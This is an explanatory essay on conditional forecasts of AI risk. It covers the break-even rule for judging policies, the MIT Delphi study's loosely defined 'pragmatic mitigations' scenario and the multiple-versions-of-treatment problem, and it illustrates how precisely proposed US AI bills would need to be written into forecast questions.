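# Conditional forecasts of AI risk and how precisely stated policies make them useful for decisions

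## What a conditional risk forecast is and when it can inform a choice

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a particular harm by a particular date. Researchers collect these estimates from specialists and from superforecasters, generalists who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. An ordinary forecast takes into account any laws and safeguards the forecaster thinks may be adopted. A conditional forecast is a probability or quantity estimated assuming that a stated condition holds. When the condition is something a government or company could decide to do, the forecast may help with that decision. Whether it helps depends at least as much on the question as on the forecaster's skill.

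### The parts of a conditional forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) contains an example of each part of a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate how much large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, might help people start an epidemic. The *outcome* is the harm whose probability the forecaster estimates, here a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The *horizon* is the period within which the outcome must occur, here one year. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% on the condition that LLMs reach several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

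The institute then asked the experts to forecast the risk with safeguards in place, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and protections built into the models. These safeguards are the forecast's *conditioning policy*, the policy or safeguard that the forecaster has to assume. Under this policy, the experts' forecasts fell back to about 0.3%, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

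Judging the safeguards also requires a *baseline*, the world with which the policy world is compared. The study uses that word for the 0.3% figure, but for an official considering DNA screening, the right baseline is the 1.5% world, which has the same capable models but lacks the safeguards. The *policy contrast* is the forecast under the policy minus the forecast under the baseline. If the forecasts under the policy had returned to exactly 0.3%, the contrast would be 0.3 − 1.5, or −1.2 percentage points a year. An official who used 0.3% as the baseline would get a contrast of zero from the same forecasts and conclude that the safeguards do nothing.

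The policy contrast is a difference between two probabilities, and a percentage reduction can hide how small that difference is. Halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 removes a hundred times as much risk as halving a threat of 1 in 100,000. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make this point in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* to argue for a measure they call absolute risk mitigation. This measure is the probability of the harm without the policy minus the probability with it, which is the policy contrast with the opposite sign.

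### The break-even rule

The simplest way to use a policy contrast is to adopt the policy if the fall in probability, times the loss that the harm would cause, exceeds what the policy costs:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of the harm under the baseline, p₁ is its probability under the policy, L is the loss and C is the cost. Dividing both sides by L shows that the policy is worth having if it lowers the probability of the harm by more than C/L.

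In a hypothetical case, a government is considering a rule that AI developers must let outside testers examine each new model before release. Over ten years the rule would cost $2 billion, including the value of the products it delays. Forecasters put the chance of a $500 billion AI-assisted attack on the power grid during that period at 3% without the rule and 2% with it. That reduction of one percentage point gives an expected saving of $5 billion, which exceeds the rule's cost. The rule would break even if it reduced the chance by 0.4 percentage points ($2 billion divided by $500 billion). If the forecasters had expected it to lower the chance only to 2.8%, the expected saving would have been $1 billion and the government would do better without the rule.

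The arithmetic assumes that the harm happens either in full or not at all, and that C already includes every side effect of the rule. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $500 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $5 billion, which many people would dispute if a country could not recover from the larger loss.

Even so, the break-even point shows when a forecast is worth asking for. If everyone the government trusts expects the testing rule to lower the risk by between 0.6 and 2 points, the government should adopt it, and a more exact forecast would not change that decision. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 1 point, some fall below the break-even point of 0.4 and others above it, so a better forecast could settle whether to adopt the rule. Decision theorists call the expected gain from such a forecast the value of information. The overall level of risk does not affect this calculation,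 since a fall from 30% to 29% is worth the same $5 billion as a fall from 3% to 2%. Learning that an attack is ten times more likely than people had thought therefore strengthens the case for the rule only if the rule would then lower the risk by more points. It would if testing removed a third of the risk whatever the starting level.

When there are several options, a forecast can also matter by changing how they rank. In an example from Karger and colleagues, one policy costs $1 million and reduces risk by 1%, another costs $100 million and reduces it by 2%, and a third costs $1 billion and reduces it by 5%. The $1 million policy removes the most risk per dollar, but a decision-maker who can spend up to $100 million should still prefer the $100 million policy, because it removes the most risk within the budget. A forecast of that policy's effect matters to them if the effect might be below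 1%, since the $1 million policy would then remove more risk for less money. Learning whether the effect is 2% or 3% would not change their choice. If there is no cap on the budget, the break-even rule applies to each increase in price. If the reductions are in percentage points, moving from the $1 million policy to the $100 million policy removes one more point of risk for an extra $99 million, which is worth paying if the harm would cost more than $9.9 billion.

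In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same logic to human extinction. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Because spending may not remove the whole risk, Jones scales this value by how well the spending works. His baseline case has a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best annual budget is 15.8% of GDP.

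For small budgets Jones gives an approximation:

share of GDP to spend ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT)

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate and T is the number of years of spending. In the baseline case willingness to pay is 0.6 and T is 10. Setting the budget to zero and solving for ξ gives one sixth, so the approximation has a break-even point of its own: if a year's GDP would remove less than about a sixth of the removable risk, the best budget is nothing. Jones's simulations draw ξ evenly from 0 to 0.99, a range that takes in almost every degree of success and failure. Across them the average best budget exceeds 8% of GDP, and the cases where spending is not worthwhile combine a low risk with ineffective measures. A forecast of how dangerous AI is would move the break-even point. It would not tell a government on which side of that point its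 actual programmes lie, and for that somebody has to forecast what particular measures would do.

### Catastrophe, fast progress and named rules

Published forecasts of AI risk address several different questions, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. The simplest question is how likely a catastrophe is. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is, by the end of 2050, to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. These forecasts are a reason to take the subject seriously, but they give no reason to prefer one response over another, because each forecast averages over all the responses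 that the forecaster thinks governments might make.

The same survey asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, more than a tenth of the world's population will die within a five-year period as a result of AI. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

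These forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress, which a legislature cannot set directly, so the gap between 2% and 10% should not be read as the effect of a policy. A legislature can limit the computing power that companies use to train models, or require a delay before release. To connect either measure to the 2% figure, it would need to know how much the measure slows progress and what else it changes. The limit might push development into other countries, for instance. The institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". That helps a government decide how much effort to put into preparing, but not which preparations to make.

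A forecast bears directly on a choice when it compares how likely the harm is if somebody adopts a named rule with how likely it is if they do not. The forecasts about DNA screening come close to this form. Some of them also depend on conditions about AI capabilities, and soon after the biosecurity survey, research that the institute did with SecureBio indicated that models had already reached some of the capabilities that the experts had treated as hypothetical. For those capabilities, the condition has been met, and the remaining choice is which safeguards to adopt.

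In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using forecasts of this kind to trigger regulation. AI forecasting systems with access to the laboratories' code and research notes would estimate the probability of a biological disaster if a model is deployed, at horizons from one to twelve months. Deployment is a suitable condition because a regulator can allow or forbid it. To learn what forbidding it would achieve, the regulator would also need the probability of a disaster if the company holds the model back.

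A forecast of whether a policy will come about is different again. The median expert in the institute's 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A company can use that number to plan a product launch, but a minister deciding whether to impose such a restriction can't use it to judge whether the restriction would work.

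### Why forecasting tournaments neglected policy

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that such tournaments have played only a marginal part in policy debates. Organisers had concentrated on tracking trends and had seldom asked how the policies in dispute would change them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tournaments could show that talented amateurs out-predicted public health professionals on near-term questions, but this was of little use to an official choosing between several measures on a limited budget. The paper calls this a gap between rigour and relevance.

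An organiser can score a forecast of next month's deaths by waiting a month, but nobody can score a forecast of how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. That would require observing the same country both with and without the mandate. Tournaments that insisted on scorable questions therefore avoided the ones policy-makers most needed answered.

Practice has advanced since 2021, but problems remain. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive writes that conditional policy forecasts are "often the most helpful forecasts for decision-makers", giving as an example forecasts of how far various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The chief executive says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, but most of the details are confidential, so outsiders cannot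 check how much difference the forecasts made. The post also lists fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision-makers' needs among the big problems still to solve. It responds to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, in which a forecaster once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold argues that the field has not proved very useful.

*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former UK Treasury adviser who now directs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, argues that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions no official has asked, while senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at. This is a fair warning to anyone writing precise conditions, because a precisely worded question about a policy nobody is considering has no value for a decision. The director adds that officials do not care whether one forecaster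 is 2% more accurate than another, and that forecasting is useful when two people in the same room find that their forecasts are 40% apart. The break-even rule supports this in part, since a small gain in accuracy rarely moves an estimate across the break-even point, while two forecasts that are far apart often fall on either side of it. However, a difference of two percentage points also matters when the break-even point falls within it.

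The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in the words of their essay's title, that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The break-even rule partly answers this objection, because an estimate can be quite wrong and still fall on the correct side of the break-even point, which is all the rule requires. But the break-even point falls as the potential loss grows. If the invented testing rule guarded against a loss of $100 trillion, its break-even point would be 0.002 percentage points, and forecasters probably cannot distinguish an effect that small from no effect. The objection is therefore strongest for extinction and weakest for harms such as cybercrime, where forecasters can learn from yearly figures.

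### How a policy contrast can mislead

Even when a decision-maker can choose between the two scenarios being compared, the difference between their forecasts may be wrong or mean little. Forecasters have weak incentives to be accurate, because those who answer carelessly or shade the number towards a policy they favour will seldom face a result that exposes the error. The difference may also include a selection effect, which comes from the circumstances in which governments adopt the policy rather than from the policy itself. For example, a strict AI law may be most likely after a serious accident.

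Other faults come from the wording. If the question leaves the baseline unclear, one forecaster may compare the testing rule with no regulation and another with the regulation they expect anyway, so their estimates of the rule's effect will measure different things. Respondents may also interpret the policy itself differently. If one takes "outside testing" to mean an afternoon with the finished model and another takes it to mean six months with access to everything, the median of their answers is not a forecast for either policy. The policy may also be too vague for anyone to carry out. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a survey in which experts judged AI risks on the assumption that organisations and governments make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks". A government could not tell from that description which laws to pass.

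## What a vague policy scenario measures: the MIT study of "pragmatic mitigations"

The survey that asked experts to assume "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They explained why they described the policy so briefly and printed many of the experts' comments. The explanation and comments let us examine what people forecast when a question mentions a policy without specifying what is in it.

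### How the study worked and what it found

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, most of them at universities and other research organisations. The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November they could revise their answers after seeing the spread of the panel's ratings and the reasons others gave. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

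For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. The points an expert gave to that level are their probability of a catastrophe by 2030. Experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the wording of both alongside the data. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and add no further mitigations specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI", but the definition doesn't specify what those efforts are.

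Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%. The table gives the averages for some of the risks experts considered most serious.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points |
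|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 7 |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing its own goals) | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Mean severity also fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and all 24 decreases were statistically significant. Experts therefore agreed that the world with mitigations would be safer, although they may have had very different mitigations in mind.

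Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks respond better to mitigation, mitigation may already be under way, or a risk that starts higher may have more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations. Room to fall cannot be the whole explanation, because power centralisation started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by less.

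Another possible reason, suggested by the experts' comments, is that they pictured different policies for different risks. One expert who rated power centralisation wrote that "pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition", and expected little from antitrust law within five years. Another, rating competitive dynamics, imagined AI developers setting up a mutual insurance company and using it to police one another, with small nudges from government. If many experts did this, the gap between the two falls partly reflects which policies they pictured.

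### Why the researchers kept the scenario short

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief. A more specific scenario, such as one that set spending at a percentage of GDP, might have anchored experts on a figure that even specialists would struggle to interpret in practice. It would also have included assumptions about future policy that experts might reasonably reject. Without any description, some experts might have assumed the best possible response and others the worst. The researchers settled on a single sentence and tested it with six experts, who took it to mean realistic near-term measures.

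These are good reasons in a study that set out to rank risks. The 24 risks include biased hiring, bioweapons and the energy use of data centres, and no package of laws short enough for a survey could deal with them all. A separate package for each risk would have lengthened a questionnaire that already covered two scenarios, seven kinds of actor and 14 industries. It would also have made the risks harder to compare, since a low figure might only mean that the package for that risk was strong. The second scenario is a reasonably good check on the ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks, for instance, stay near the top even when experts assume somebody responds to the danger.

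The researchers acknowledge that experts "may have imagined different policy packages", which adds noise to comparisons between the scenarios. They also list as limitations that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones governments or companies should adopt, or how easily anyone could reduce each risk. They suggest a separate Delphi study to address these questions.

The comments show how much the policies experts imagined could differ. On misalignment, one expert expected much of the improvement to come from slowing AI progress and from rules forcing laboratories to adopt basic internal security. Another thought that current pragmatic approaches would reduce the same risk only "by a relatively small amount". For dangerous capabilities, an expert listed controls on computing power, compulsory testing before release, and incident reporting. For the loss of human agency, an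 expert had in mind labels showing the origin of content, takedowns, and screens that let users choose between services.

The researchers picked these excerpts partly because they were distinct from one another, so they do not show how common each reading was. Seeing other people's reasons can help a panel agree on what a question means, but the excerpts come from the second and third rounds, and some wide differences remained even after panelists had seen one another's reasons.

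Readers may still take the gap between the two scenarios as a measure of what policy can do, and some material around the study encourages this. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, ranks the risks by how much mitigations reduce their severity. MIT also argues that the size of the risks under pragmatic mitigations suggests "significantly more action is required". Whether that follows depends on which measures the experts had in mind. A remaining risk of 12% is a poor guide to what stronger measures could achieve if the experts pictured light ones, but it could mean that little more can be done if they pictured the strongest measures any government would plausibly adopt.

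### An average over imagined policies

A *policy version* is one concrete package of measures that fits a broader description. Someone who has to forecast the risk under "pragmatic mitigations" may have several versions in mind and find some more natural than others. Write w(v) for the weight that this respondent gives to version v, with the weights adding up to 1, and p(v) for the risk they expect if that version is in place. Their answer is then

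answer = Σ w(v) × p(v)

where the sum runs over all the versions they consider. Few people would work this out explicitly. A respondent who pictures only one package gives it a weight of 1, and the formula returns their forecast for that package. The panel's mean averages again, this time over n people who each have their own weights and their own forecasts:

panel mean = (1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ wᵢ(v) × pᵢ(v)

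The published figure is this mean. A government choosing between versions would need the weights and the forecasts for each version, which it cannot work out from the mean.

Suppose a risk is 21% under business as usual and three packages all count as pragmatic mitigations: voluntary testing by AI companies, a law requiring outside testing before release, and an international cap on the computing power used to train models. Two panels consider the packages, and every member gives each one a weight of one third.

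| Policy version | Risk according to Panel A | Risk according to Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 20% | 4% |
| Compulsory outside testing | 12% | 12% |
| Cap on computing power | 4% | 20% |
| Published answer | 12% | 12% |

Panel A thinks that only firm limits will make much difference. Panel B thinks that a cap would push training into secrecy and end the cooperation between companies that makes voluntary testing work. Both panels publish an answer of 12%, which gives a policy contrast of −9 points. The government should choose the cap if Panel A is right, because it would remove 17 points of risk, but if Panel B is right it would remove only one point and be the worst of the three packages. Suppose each package must lower the risk by at least 5 points to be worth adopting. The contrast published by both panels easily meets that threshold, but a government that adopted the cap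 because of it would be making a mistake if Panel B is right.

The answer can also change while respondents' forecasts for the three packages stay at 4%, 12% and 20%. Suppose respondents come to associate "pragmatic mitigations" mainly with the 4% package. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the answer becomes 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.1 × 20, or 8%. A news story about one of the packages might cause such a shift between two surveys.

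This matters for the count of five risks that remained above 10%, because all five were at only 11% or 12%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. A modest change in the policies that experts pictured could also move risks across it.

A bigger panel won't solve the problem, though the researchers' word "noise" might suggest it would. Random errors tend to cancel as more people answer, and differences in interpretation partly cancel too, but the result is only a more stable average over the packages that people happen to imagine. A thousand experts could estimate the 12% in the example to within a fraction of a point without revealing whether the panel prefers voluntary testing or a cap. The forecast under business as usual is also an average of this kind, since existing practices will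 change over five years.

### When an average over versions is the right answer

Epidemiologists and statisticians have met this problem before. *Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) criticised studies that estimate how many deaths obesity causes by comparing people of different weights. It argued that these studies do not specify how people's weight would be changed, although different methods could lead to different death rates even if everyone ended up with the same body mass index.

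Mark Jones (2024), in *Paper 1*, a set of notes on the article, describes the thought experiment that opens the article. To inform a policy on obesity, researchers run three randomised trials, one of an exercise programme, one of a diet and one of both together. All three lower weight and mortality, but mortality differs from trial to trial. A policy-maker can choose the programme that reduces deaths the most. An observational study produces a single figure for "the effect of obesity", which looks more general but matches none of the programmes. To interpret it as the effect of an intervention, the analyst has to assume either that every way of losing weight affects mortality equally, which is unlikely, or that the intervention is a complicated mixture of changes that would give obese people the same mix of habits as everyone else, which nobody could carry out.

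The formal name for the difficulty is *multiple versions of treatment*. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome if a person receives treatment a in version k. Much of causal inference assumes that versions make no difference to the outcome, so that

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for any two versions k and k′. The equivalent assumption for a forecast is that p(v) is the same for every version a respondent takes seriously. The weights then stop mattering, and a vague question has a definite answer. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. A respondent might expect voluntary testing and compulsory testing to leave unemployment equally high but to differ greatly in their effect on cyberattacks. "Pragmatic mitigations" could therefore be precise enough for some of the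 24 risks and much too loose for others.

The paper also defends averages when the person choosing a treatment does not control which version of it is given. Its main example is surgery, where the versions are the surgeons. A patient who can decide whether to have an operation but not who performs it needs to know the average result over the surgeons they might get. A health service comparing surgery with radiation for cancer also needs an average, because its best surgeon cannot do all the operations.

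A parliament may pass an AI law that requires "appropriate" testing and leave a regulator to write the rules. Members deciding how to vote would then want a forecast averaged over the rules the regulator might write, weighted by how likely each is. VanderWeele and Hernan define the overall effect of a treatment in a similar way, using the version each person would actually receive. An insurer or a bank planning for the next five years might also want an average over likely government responses.

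The MIT scenario does not specify who chooses the measures, so experts have no process to base their weights on. The weights may reflect the measures an expert works on, has read about recently or considers sensible, which may not be the ones governments are likely to adopt. Even accurate weights would be of limited use to a government that will write the rules itself, because it can choose which version to adopt.

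In a reply titled *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl disputes Hernán and Taubman's view of obesity. He argues that obesity has a well-defined effect on health whatever method someone uses to change it. Scientists can ask what would happen if a person's body fat changed and everything else stayed the same, just as they can ask how tyre pressure affects a ride without saying how the pressure changed. Pearl argues that such knowledge helps with policy. For example, if research showed that smoking had no effect on cancer, nobody would need a separate study to learn that higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer rates.

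A version of this argument applies to AI forecasts. "No criminal group obtains a copy of a leading model" describes a state of the world, and a forecast conditional on it could help with judging many different security policies. "Pragmatic mitigations", however, refers to actions without specifying which ones. Pearl treats such cases separately, using the instruction to "paint the wall red or blue" as an example. On this narrower point, he and the epidemiologists agree that a partly specified action gives a range of values and that producing a single value requires further assumptions. In the example with three packages, the range for either panel is 4% to 20%, and the respondents' weights are the further assumptions that turn it into 12%.

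Comparing two vague policies can also mislead. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) examines treatments that bundle several smaller ones into a single variable. It shows that the weights behind the reported effect of having more of the bundle are not unique and can be negative. This can happen even with random assignment, and it becomes more likely as the number of smaller treatments grows.

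A survey can produce a similar result. Suppose researchers ask about the risk under "modest" and then "strong" efforts to make AI safe. One respondent believes the risk would be 6% with modest security for model files and 5% with strong security, but 12% with modest outside testing and 10% with strong testing. When the question says "modest", the respondent thinks mostly of security and gives it 80% of the weight, so the answer is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12, or 7.2%. When it says "strong", the respondent thinks mostly of testing and gives that 80% of the weight, so the answer is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10, or 9%. Strong efforts appear to raise the risk, although the respondent believes that strengthening either measure would lower it.

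### Disagreement about effects and disagreement about meaning

Two experts who give 8% and 16% for the risk under pragmatic mitigations may agree about how well each policy would work and differ only over which policies the question meant. Suppose both believe that voluntary testing would leave a risk of 20%, compulsory testing 12% and a computing cap 4%. One gives equal weight to compulsory testing and the cap and answers 8%. The other gives equal weight to voluntary and compulsory testing and answers 16%. Clearer wording would bring their answers together. The same answers could also come from two experts who both have compulsory testing in mind but disagree about how much risk it would leave, in which case they would need evidence about testing.

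Heiler and Knaus (2021), in *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?*, developed a way to separate these two sources of difference in data on real programmes. They applied it to Job Corps, an American training scheme. Access to the scheme raised women's earnings by less than men's, largely because women more often trained for low-paid service jobs and men for better-paid crafts. When Heiler and Knaus gave both groups the same mix of courses in their calculations, 73% of the gender gap in the effect on earnings disappeared. They also found that smoking appeared to reduce birth weight most among white mothers partly because white mothers who smoked did so more heavily.

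The same approach works for forecasts. Let w̄(v) be the average weight that the panel gives to version v. Each respondent's answer then splits into two parts:

answerᵢ = Σ w̄(v) × pᵢ(v) + Σ [wᵢ(v) − w̄(v)] × pᵢ(v)

The part before the plus sign is what respondent i would have answered if everyone had read the phrase the same way, so differences in it are disagreements about effects. The part after the plus sign comes from the respondent's own reading of the phrase. For the experts who answered 8% and 16% while agreeing about every policy, the average weights are 25% on voluntary testing, 50% on compulsory testing and 25% on the cap. With those weights, both would have answered 12%. The entire 8-point gap between them comes from their own readings, which contribute −4 and +4 points.

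Differences in meaning can also hide disagreement. If Panels A and B from the earlier example were combined, every member would answer 12% and the spread would be zero. This would look like consensus, even though the two panels are 16 percentage points apart on two of the three policies. Agreement after several rounds of a Delphi study is therefore reassuring only if the participants also agree on what they are forecasting.

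Heiler and Knaus could separate the two sources because they had records of the courses people took and how much they smoked. The MIT study asked for one distribution per risk and scenario, so nobody can do the same calculation with its results. Statistical methods exist for data in which the versions are unrecorded. Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, use a mixture-of-experts model, which combines several simpler models, to estimate differences between unobserved versions, and they report that it performs well in numerical experiments. With a panel of a few dozen people, asking them what they meant would be simpler and more reliable. Researchers could ask respondents to list the measures they assumed, or to give a separate forecast for each of two or three named packages. Either would test whether respondents read the scenario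 the same way, and the separate forecasts would also supply the missing values of p(v).

### What "cost-effective" takes for granted

The word "cost-effective" causes a different problem from vagueness, because experts who are told to assume cost-effective efforts learn something about the result they are supposed to forecast. It is a little like asking how many patients would recover if doctors gave them an effective drug. A measure is cost-effective only if it achieves enough to justify its cost. By the break-even rule, a measure that costs anything and has no effect cannot qualify.

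The scenario refers only to "efforts", which can fail, but its wording still encourages lower risk estimates. Estimates fell for all 24 risks, and some of that fall may have occurred because experts accepted the description as given, and some because they rated two scenarios together, one of which sounds better. An expert on overreliance noticed that their own estimate had shifted by about five points, and wondered how much cognitive bias lay behind "a round number like 5-10%".

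Some experts took the word "cost-effective" in the opposite direction. One called it "troublesome" and compared AI with nuclear power, where operators do not economise on safety. This expert seems to have read it as "cheap", and thought that cheap measures would still leave substantial harm. Another, writing about false information, struggled to think of any intervention that was both cost-effective and equal to the scale of the problem. Taken literally, the scenario assumes that such an intervention exists. This expert may instead have assumed that governments would try something inadequate, in which case they were forecasting a different scenario from experts who accepted the premise.

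The word can bias the panel's mean as well as each expert's answer, because people looking for a cost-effective policy will tend to choose the one they believe in. If half of a panel shares Panel A's forecasts for the three packages and half shares Panel B's, the panel's average forecast is 12% for each package. But if every member pictures only the package they consider most effective, half will assume the cap, half will assume voluntary testing, and all of them will answer 4%. The published mean will then be 4%, a third of the panel's average forecast for each actual policy.

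In general,

panel mean = Σ [w̄(v) × p̄(v) + cov(w(v), p(v))]

where p̄(v) is the panel's average forecast for version v and the covariance measures whether the people who give a version more weight also expect it to leave more risk. When experts picture the policies they favour, the covariance is negative and the panel mean makes mitigation look more effective than the panel would judge any one package to be. Researchers can avoid this by stating what governments and companies do and how much they spend, and leaving respondents to judge whether it works.

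## How to write the policy into the question

A question writer who avoids words like "effective" and describes only what governments and companies do still has to decide how much detail to give. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress at the end of 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. A forecaster told to assume "a federal AI safety law" could reasonably picture any of them, but they differ in many details that could change a forecast. The MONITOR Act would forbid companies to release an advanced model without approval, the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

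### What the description has to fix

The description has to state who acts and what they do. In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration how it decides to limit access to advanced models. Their letter, from the office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), lists restrictions on development, release, export, access by foreign nationals, access by customers and continued deployment. A ban on development stops a model from being built, while a ban on exports still allows domestic sales. If a question refers only to "restrictions on dangerous models", each forecaster has to guess which of the six it covers.

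When a rule applies also matters. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. A rule that applies only at release does nothing about harm the model causes before then, while the company's own staff are using it.

The question also needs a threshold for which models or companies the policy covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the original FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. Other drafts add a test of company size. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, compares a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The draft covers "frontier developers" only if their gross revenue exceeds $50 million, while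 the state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers. A start-up with revenue of $20 million that trains a very large model would be a frontier developer under the state laws but not under the draft. A forecaster who mainly fears reckless newcomers would therefore expect the draft to reduce risk much less than the state laws.

A policy's start date and duration determine how much of the forecast period it affects. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the President signed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin on 1 July 2028. They would then be in force for only six of the 24 months covered by a forecast of harm in 2027 and 2028.

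The question also needs to specify enforcement precisely, because penalties and stop orders can have very different effects. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise both civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. If a company expects to earn more from an early release than it would pay in fines, it may release the model early and pay the fine.

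Finally, the question should specify whether forecasters should assume that companies obey the rule, and which responses to it they may consider. Companies might train models just below the threshold or move abroad. Criminals might switch to models that the rule does not cover. States might pass stricter laws, which the SAFE AI Act would allow. A sensible default is to fix whatever the decision-maker controls and let forecasters judge everything else. If the question adds that other countries adopt similar rules, the answer is a forecast of what would happen under an international agreement, which Congress cannot create by passing a law.

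### Enactment, implementation and compliance

"The approval law is in place" could mean that the President has signed it, that the regulator is ruling on applications, or that companies are obeying the rulings. Years can separate these three conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, points to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents operators must report.

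The institute finds a similar gap in a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. How strong the requirement was would therefore depend on how many staff and tools CAISI had.

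A hypothetical approval law shows how much the forecasts can differ. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is 10% without the law. It falls to 4% if the regulator is ready on time and companies comply fully, and to 7% if the regulator is ready but some companies evade the rule. If the regulator is not ready, the law has no effect. Forecasters give the regulator a 60% chance of being ready if the law passes, and a 70% chance of getting full compliance if it is ready. The risk with a ready regulator is then 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 7%, or 4.9%. The risk if the law passes is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 4.9%, or about 6.9%.

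| Condition in the question | Risk | Policy contrast |
|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 6.9% | −3.1 points |
| The regulator is working on time | 4.9% | −5.1 points |
| The regulator is working and companies comply fully | 4.0% | −6.0 points |

A member of Congress deciding how to vote needs the 6.9% figure, because passing the law doesn't guarantee that it will work. If the law must lower the risk by four percentage points to be worth passing, it falls short on this figure, but it would have met the threshold in a forecast that assumed a working regulator. The other figures help with later decisions. For example, if more money for staff raised the chance of a timely start from 60% to 80%, it would lower the risk by 0.2 × 5.1, or about one point. A budget committee could compare that reduction with the cost of the staff.

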